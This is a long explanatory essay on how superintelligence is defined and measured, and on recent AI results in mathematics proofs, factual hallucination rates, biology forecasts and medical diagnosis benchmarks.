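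Only 170 of the 549 people they invited replied, and many of those had attended conferences the two organised. The 29 who replied from a list of the most-cited AI researchers were more cautious, with medians of 5% and 50%.

In a much larger survey in 2023, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. When the same team, led by Katja Grace, had asked a year earlier, the date was 2060. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When the team asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had not seen any of the models in Epoch's test.

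## 2023 to 2026: definitions that set a testable threshold

Rewording one survey question moved the researchers' forecast by 69 years, so a forecast of superintelligence is of little use until people agree on what would count. Vague definitions like Bostrom's ("virtually all domains") did little harm for a long time, because a machine that beat people usually did so at only one task, such as chess, and clearly didn't qualify.

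ChatGPT and its rivals were harder to classify. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, judged that these models could match a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple programming, but were much weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig called the models AGI that year because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a model also has to do the tasks reliably. A definition such as "greatly exceeds humans" cannot settle this dispute, because it does not specify how many tasks a system may fail.

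### The Legg–Hutter score

The most exact definition of machine intelligence is older than these models. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here, π is the agent, the machine or person whose intelligence we want to measure. An environment μ is a task that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. V is the total reward the agent can expect, which cannot exceed 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The score is the agent's average reward over all computable tasks,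 with simpler tasks weighted more. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many tasks. Legg and Hutter gave simpler tasks more weight because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

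Nobody can compute the score, as Schaul and colleagues explain in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

Researchers can only approximate the universal intelligence measure. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs to serve as tasks and discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to a move. About 90% of the programs responded in time. The results depend on the programming language, since a language that describes lists compactly gives more weight to tasks about lists.

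The score separates general ability from narrow skill. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. But they did not know how a person would score. They suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information. Without a human score, the formula cannot show where superintelligence begins.

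The score would also be a poor measure of medical skill. A program that described a hospital and its patients would presumably be very long, so diagnosis would carry almost no weight, and two systems that differed only in medical skill would score nearly the same. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, not as a literal measurement. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, is at the top of this continuum. Nobody can build it because, like the score, it is not computable.

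### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues took a more practical approach and compared machines with people. They rated performance and generality separately, which gives a grid. The examples in the grid are theirs and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
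| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none (this would be superintelligence) |

The chess program Stockfish is therefore superhuman but narrow. Deep Blue beat the world champion but is one level lower, presumably because one close match does not show that it would beat everyone.

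A diagnostic system is harder to assign a level. Level 2 is a safe rating for MYCIN, and anything higher is a guess. It got higher ratings than all eight of the doctors and students in its 1979 test, as level 5 would require, but only five of them were specialists, and its lead over the best of those five was narrow. Researchers would need a sample of at least a hundred or so specialists to tell the 90th percentile from the 99th.

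A general model's rating depends on its performance on "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, a model is superhuman at 45, competent at 20 and less than competent at 35. The model is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%, even though it is superhuman at 45 tasks. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but did not choose a number.

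Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for the Competent level (level 2) and write that current models are not yet general enough to reach it, which leaves the models of 2026 at Emerging. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to level 4. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with Astra, the claim could therefore have meant level 2 or level 4.

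*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality. A system at the fourth level can handle most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth can handle every task in all of them. This would separate "most" from "all", but "virtually all", the usual phrase in definitions of superintelligence, falls between them.

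The grid also lacked a test. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores a model from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. A score of 100% means that the model matches a well-educated adult, so the scale cannot measure superintelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, said it was still unclear how far AI was from matching human cognitive abilities, and proposed a list of abilities to test.

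Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in such tests should have AI tools, and thought it might depend on the task. For example, it makes sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver whose car has modern safety features.

### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold than level 5, because a system could outperform every individual physicist and still achieve less than physicists do together. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that takes at most a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to match 200,000 years of expert work in at most one year. It has to do this on virtually all tasks, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,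 does not qualify.

The 2010 date keeps the human standard from rising to the point where people could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues think people starting in 2010 could not build one in ten years. Researchers had not done so by 2020, although they were not all working together on it.

Nobody could run this contest, and Genewein and colleagues offer the threshold only as an informal guide. The closest substitute is a problem that a research field has failed to solve for a decade or more. They mention AI runs that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Results like this suggest AI may already meet the threshold on some mathematical problems, though probably far fewer than tens of thousands of people had worked on those problems.

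The time limit is hard to apply to medicine, because a superintelligence could not speed up a trial that follows patients for five years. To meet the limit, it would have to answer the question without such a trial.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. An advantage of this definition is that the people could use any technology they liked. Genewein and colleagues set it aside partly because it might set a much higher bar, since people who used AI to extend their own abilities could keep contributing long after the system had passed the first threshold.

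Their other reason is that the definition could lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that people would have no role. Even if people could add nothing to the system's reasoning, they would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. A hospital might be unable to improve on a system's treatment plans and still have to decide with each patient what the treatment should achieve.

### Speed of learning and margins over experts

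*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that generality is the wrong target. It claims that people seem general only because they do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by a computer's standards. The paper instead proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot. The measure of success is how quickly the system learns.

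Their main argument is that a system that divides a fixed amount of computing power among many tasks has less for each one than a specialist has. They expect a single AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at each, unless it contains specialised parts of its own. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, so it has less force against definitions that do not. The Legg–Hutter score favours simple problems, and Morris and colleagues count only tasks that people value.

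Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since the first is about what a brain could do in principle and the second is about what it can do in a lifetime.

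Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is closer to superintelligence than its name suggests. It still covers every task people can do, and drops only the requirement that the system be good at all of them at once. They do not specify how fast the system must learn, and they leave others to decide which tasks are useful.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does give numbers. He groups tasks into families, such as a set of diagnostic cases, and compares the system with a group of experts on each family:

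margin = (system's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

To count as a superintelligence, a system needs a margin of about 2, which corresponds to the usual 95% standard of statistical evidence, on at least 95% of the families. It must also work efficiently, coordinate well and keep improving itself.

Suppose a system scores 0.80 on 25 diagnostic cases and a panel of specialists scores 0.74. If the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√25 = 0.03. The margin is 0.06/0.03 = 2, so the system passes. With 2,500 cases, the standard error would be only 0.003, and a lead of 0.006 would be enough. The margin therefore measures how confident researchers can be that the system is better, not how much better it is. Few people would call a system superintelligent for a lead of 0.006. Yet a system far ahead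 of the experts in every family would not meet the definition if it had stopped improving.

Chojecki also proves that a less advanced, self-improving system will eventually reach this level. The proof assumes that each margin keeps growing until it is large enough, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

### Medical, humanist and personal superintelligence

While researchers were raising the threshold, companies began using the word for less ambitious systems. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build superintelligence for everyone. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) presents it as a tool for personal empowerment, and PPC Land's *Meta CEO unveils personal superintelligence vision for everyone* quotes him as wanting people to direct it "towards what they value in their own lives". "Personal" describes who directs the system, not how capable it must be.

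Microsoft followed in November. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) begins with the usual meaning of superintelligence, an AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says the company will instead build a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control, work within set limits and usually specialise in one domain. According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Microsoft accepts that this approach will sacrifice some capability.

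Suleyman's main example is "medical superintelligence", which he expects within a few years, citing Microsoft's own results on difficult published cases. He describes it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis and highly capable planning and prediction in clinics. "Expert" is only level 3 on Morris and colleagues' scale, so a system could fit this description without being better than the best doctors. Bostrom's convention allows the phrase because it names the field, but he would expect such a system to be far better than people in that field.

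Suleyman expects the narrower kind of system to be easier to control, which is a reasonable argument for building it. But calling both kinds "superintelligence" could cause legal confusion. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. If governments adopted that ban, they would have to make clear whether it covered a diagnostic program.

### One system under three definitions

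A hypothetical system diagnoses every disease more accurately than any doctor and plans treatment equally well. It can do nothing outside medicine, and it learns nothing new after its release.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical superintelligence (Suleyman) | yes | it is at least expert-level across diagnosis and plans well |
| Artificial superintelligence (Morris and colleagues) | no | it is superhuman, but only in one field |
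| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | no | it cannot learn new tasks |

Now suppose the system's makers let it keep learning, and after a week of study it can surpass the best lawyers, or the best people in any other occupation. It would then meet Goldfeder and colleagues' definition, even if it forgot medicine while it learned law. It would meet Morris and colleagues' definition only if it kept its old skills as it acquired new ones, until it was better than everyone at most cognitive tasks. To meet DeepMind's threshold, it would also have to outperform whole research fields.

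## 2024 to 2026: how far speed and accuracy go in science

Mathematics is the science in which AI has come closest to outperforming a whole research field. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize of $1 million, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that skilled forecasters still gave only a 10% chance that another of the prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven, was solved on 20 November.

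### The Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and invariant subspaces

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the spacing of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from an easily described set, lie on a single line. If he was right, there is a limit to how irregular the primes can be. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the conjecture implies that the standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

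Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He supplied the starting point, a way of combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then moved ahead of him in areas of number theory he did not know well. The proof does not show that Claude would have succeeded without an expert to guide it.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, the formulas differ only in their minus signs. Those signs make the determinant much easier to calculate, because they allow shortcuts. For a 50 × 50 grid, a standard method finds the determinant in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps, while the best known method for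 the permanent takes about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. For an n × n grid, the number of additions and multiplications would eventually exceed n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum that each company proved, where c is some positive constant:

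Anthropic: e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: e^(c × (log n)^(5/4))

A fixed power nᵏ equals e^(k × log n), so raising the logarithm to any power above 1 is enough to overtake it eventually. Both minimums are still far below 2ⁿ, so the computation actually needed could fall anywhere in a wide range. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, who thinks the result goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

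On 2 December Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. A rotation of ordinary space about a vertical axis, for example, moves most points but maps the axis and the horizontal plane through the centre onto themselves. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, also maps some smaller flat part of the space into itself, and Claude constructed one that does not.

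### Why mathematics moved first

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that Lean's check is far stricter than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. One independent program checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

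People still had to make sure that the code proved the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled without errors, the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. Human judgement matters most for the first check, because a flawless proof of a slightly wrong statement would pass the other three. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the same concern. The auditors traced every definition back to basics to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces.

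An AI can learn from thousands of attempts, but only if the marking is extremely accurate. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a correct proof. A model that makes 5,000 attempts will produce five correct proofs on average, and has a better than 99% chance of at least one. A perfect checker would accept only the correct proofs. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of the bad attempts would also let through about 50 of those, so only 5 of the 55 accepted proofs, or about 9%, would be right. The COVID-19 tests at the airport have the same problem.

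Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Its best checker is the clinical trial, which takes years and exposes patients to risk. Under the usual statistical standard, about one useless drug in 40 will still look effective. If researchers tested 5,000 drugs and only five worked, about 125 of the others would look effective too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the skill might not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are fairly close, because Yudkowsky's prediction covers only what can be definitely tested, and there is no such test for a wedding plan.

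A proof can also be correct and almost unreadable. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most cannot yet explain why. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove.

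### Guessing at facts

When a model answers a factual question, usually nothing checks the answer before the user reads it. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, counted only over the questions it fails to answer correctly.

In November 2026 the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from late October, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

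Astra's rate of 59% is the share of questions it answers wrongly or declines that it answers wrongly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model can answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30 and declines 12, so about 20% of the answers it gives are false. A model that can answer only 50 correctly but has a rate of 4% gives two false answers out of 52, or just under 4%. A doctor looking up a dose might reasonably prefer the second model, although it answers far fewer questions correctly.

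Aaronson reports that Astra generated the main ideas for a new algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades, and the human authors verified and simplified Astra's work before they published it. Someone who asks the same model about a drug interaction has no such check unless they verify the answer themselves. Solving very hard problems evidently does not make a model good at recognising what it doesn't know. The gap between 59% and 4% suggests that the companies' training choices matter a great deal.

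### Amodei's forecast for biology

The best-known forecast of what such abilities could do for medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He imagined millions of copies of an AI, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicted that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expected this to include cures or prevention for most infectious diseases and cancers, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

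Amodei argued that most progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that many of them could have come much earlier. For example, biologists first noticed the DNA sequences called CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. He thought major discoveries might come ten times as often if AI made such connections sooner.

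Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power, and they help to explain why anyone would expect such a speed-up:

- An AI can take in and produce information faster than a person. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- It can hold far more in working memory and memorise far more text.
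- It can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.
- Copies can share their experience directly, so one copy's experiments can train all the others.

None of these makes cells divide faster. Amodei himself included the pace at which cells and animals grow in his list of what limits the benefits of intelligence. Data may also be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits slow the use of new technology, and the laws of physics rule some things out altogether. He expected these limits to be severe at first but thought AI would get around some of them over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with faster ones on cells.

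### Why faster analysis saves so little time

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of analysis and eight years of trials. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the analysis takes 0.2 years and the programme takes 8.2. Instantaneous analysis would save only another 0.2 years. To finish the programme ten times faster, in one year, the company would also have to cut the trials from eight years to less than ten months.

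This calculation covers a single drug. AI might also increase the number of drugs that succeed, in which case its accuracy would matter more than its speed. If one programme in ten now leads to a useful drug and better analysis raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though none would arrive much sooner.

AI could also shorten the trials by finding drugs with larger effects. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small effects, which are hard to tell from chance. By the standard formula, showing that a drug raises recovery from 50% to 60% takes about 385 patients in each group, but a rise from 50% to 80% takes only about 36. A hospital can recruit 72 patients much faster than 770. A trial that measures five-year survival would still take at least five years.

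Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since been as hopeful as Amodei. He told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, are more cautious. They write that nobody can be certain of a cure for ageing even if AI progresses far beyond human level. It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast, because his 5 to 10 years begin only once AI of the kind he described exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

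The best evidence so far of how scientists use AI is a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports that nearly half of them used AI every day, and that they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

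The seven-hour figure may be too high, because the scientists estimated their own time savings and two of the organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI. If the figure is right and scientists spend all the saved time on research, they could do about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week. The growing backlogs are what we would expect from the bottleneck sum if AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

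### Limits on what any intelligence can know

Genewein and colleagues also list six theoretical limits that would bind even a superintelligence:

| Limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. |
| Real time | An experiment on an organism or a society takes as long as it takes, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. |
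| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and building the others takes time. |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision. |
| Complexity theory | Some calculations take too many steps for any practical computer. |
| Logic | Some mathematical statements have no proof within a given system, and no program can tell whether every other program will eventually stop. |

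They add that it is hard to tell from the list whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible. The list is more useful for explaining why a more intelligent forecaster is not always more accurate.

Chance is the simplest reason that prediction has limits. Random errors in copying DNA contribute to many cancers, so a perfect forecaster might know that each of 100 people had a 30% risk of a certain cancer and still not know which 30 or so would get it.

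Other outcomes follow fixed laws but are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because an error grows roughly a thousandfold in ten doublings. A superintelligence could build better instruments, but each further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

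Computational complexity limits accuracy in a different way, because a problem may have an exact answer that takes too long to calculate. AI has now proved some of these limits. One is VP ≠ VNP, which means that no superintelligence will find a method for computing the permanent of a matrix with only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another from the following day, when OpenAI showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, an exponent that no amount of intelligence will lower. The usual school method takes about n³ steps. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the difference is between 10¹² and 10⁹ steps.

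Some supposed limits have turned out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain searches have to be. Nobody has settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Aaronson lowered his confidence that the answer is no from 97% to 95% after the hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. According to 张, Varun Kanade of Oxford told New Scientist that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods.

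These limits are often less restrictive in practice than they sound. Many of them concern the exact answer in the worst case, and an approximation may be good enough. For example, computer scientists can already efficiently estimate the permanent of a grid with no negative numbers as closely as they like.

### Patients who drop out of a trial

Missing data can limit accuracy even when the calculation is trivial. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the problem for treatment choices. Suppose doctors give a drug to 1,000 patients but manage to follow up only 800 of them, of whom 480, or 60%, recover. If none of the 200 missing patients recovered, the true rate is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. If all of them did, it is 680 out of 1,000, or 68%. In general:

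lowest possible rate = recovery rate among patients followed up × share followed up

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share missing

The range is always as wide as the share of patients who are missing, which is 20 percentage points here. A trial of a million patients with the same dropout rate would leave the same range, because the number of missing patients grows in proportion to the sample.

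Researchers often assume that the missing patients did as well as the rest, which gives a single recovery rate of 60%. This could easily be wrong, since some patients may stop attending because they feel better and others because they are too ill to travel. A weaker assumption is that the missing patients' recovery rate is within 10 percentage points of the others', or between 50% and 70%. The overall rate then lies between 58% and 62%. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In one poll before the 2024 US election, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

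The range can affect which drug a hospital chooses. Suppose an older drug is certain to cure 55% of patients, while the new drug could cure anywhere from 48% to 68%. A cautious hospital might choose the older drug because its worst case is better. Another hospital might want to minimise its greatest possible regret, meaning how far its choice could fall short of the better drug. It would choose the new drug, which could fall short by at most 7 points (55 − 48), while the older one could fall short by 13 (68 − 55). Dominitz and Manski regard both rules as reasonable and see no agreed way to choose between them.

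Even a trial with no dropouts has missing data, because no one can observe how a patient who took one drug would have responded to the other. Random assignment solves this problem when patients stay in the trial and take their assigned drug, but many do not.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of AI will be better than people at choosing credible assumptions about missing data. They point out that published machine-learning methods mostly assume, as human researchers often do, that missing cases resemble the observed ones. They allow that some future AI might find a better approach. Their argument is about common methods, not a test of any particular model. A current language model can presumably calculate the range from 48% to 68%, and might well suggest looking for the 200 missing patients in hospital and death records. If the researchers traced 100 of them, the range would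 shrink from 20 percentage points to 10.

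## 2024 to 2026: AI against doctors in diagnosis

Missing outcomes are less of a problem in diagnosis than in treatment, because doctors can usually find out later what was wrong with the patient. Researchers can therefore give an AI and several doctors the same cases and compare how many each diagnosed correctly. Since 2024 they have mostly tested general language models rather than ones designed for medicine, and the models have usually diagnosed more cases correctly than the doctors.

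### Five tests on written cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest of these comparisons. It compared hundreds of doctors with OpenAI's o1 series, language models from late 2024 that work through a problem step by step before answering.

The first cases came from the clinicopathological conferences of the New England Journal of Medicine, a long-running series that describes a puzzling patient and then gives the confirmed diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on this series since the 1950s. o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, read 143 cases and wrote a differential diagnosis for each, which is a list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition. Its score depended on what counted as success. The correct disease was at the top of the list in 52% of cases and somewhere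 on the list in 78.3%. The figure rises to 97.9% if it includes lists that contained only something close or potentially helpful.

Some of these cases might have been in the model's training data. It did slightly better on cases from before its training data ended than on later ones (79.8% against 73.5%), but the gap could easily be chance. Two doctors also judged the model's choice of next test correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

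For three other experiments, Brodeur and colleagues reused cases that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and groups of doctors had already attempted.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning (share of answers with full marks) | 20 | 98% | 59% | 35% (senior), 22% (in training) |
| Deciding how to manage the patient (median score) | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
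| Diagnosing cases that nobody had published (median score) | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The lead in the second row is very large but rests on only five cases. In the third row, six cases are too few to rule out chance. The first row measures how fully someone explains their reasoning on paper, which is easy for a language model but tedious for a doctor. On the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included, meaning dangerous conditions that a doctor must rule out even when they are unlikely. Here o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors, even those in training. For a patient with chest pain, including these diagnoses probably matters more than explaining the reasoning well.

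In the fifth experiment, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result in five cases. Doctors often get this kind of predictive-value problem wrong. The model's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's. A national sample of 553 clinicians had already attempted the same cases, and their estimates varied much more than either model's.

### 76 patients in a Boston emergency department

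In teaching cases, a doctor has already removed most of the irrelevant detail. For their last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues instead used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full version of o1, GPT-4o (another OpenAI model) and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient at three points: at triage, when staff first judge how urgent the case is; after the emergency doctor's first assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

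Two other senior doctors then scored each list out of 5, without knowing who or what had written it. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Decision point | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

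The model was furthest ahead at triage, when the record contained the least information. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, and the differences were not statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that the model is better at recalling which diseases fit a few facts, and that this advantage fades once the test results point clearly to one disease.

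The study compared o1 with only two doctors, too few to show where it would rank among a hundred. After the emergency doctor's assessment, o1 was eight patients ahead of the first doctor, who was seven ahead of the second. A different pair of doctors could easily have halved or doubled o1's lead. Both doctors were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and had only the text to go on, whereas a doctor in the room would have seen how hard the patient was breathing.

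The blinding mostly worked. One grader could not identify the source of 83.6% of the lists, and the other could not for 94.4%. But the first grader identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and wrongly for only about 1%, so some of the model's lists must have been recognisable. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. This disagreement adds noise but does not obviously favour either side.

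Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors spend much of their time deciding whom to treat first, what to do immediately and whom to admit. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur also warned that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. The o1 series was out of date when *Science* published the results in April 2026, so current models would probably score higher on the same records.

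### Microsoft's gatekeeper, panel and judge

In all these experiments, someone else had already decided which questions to ask the patient and which blood tests to order. Those decisions take considerable diagnostic skill. Sequential diagnosis means making them one at a time, each based on earlier answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this process built at Microsoft.

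Their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, uses 304 consecutive cases from the same New England Journal series, from 2017 to 2025. A doctor or an AI first reads two or three sentences about the patient. One case starts with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics have not relieved. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

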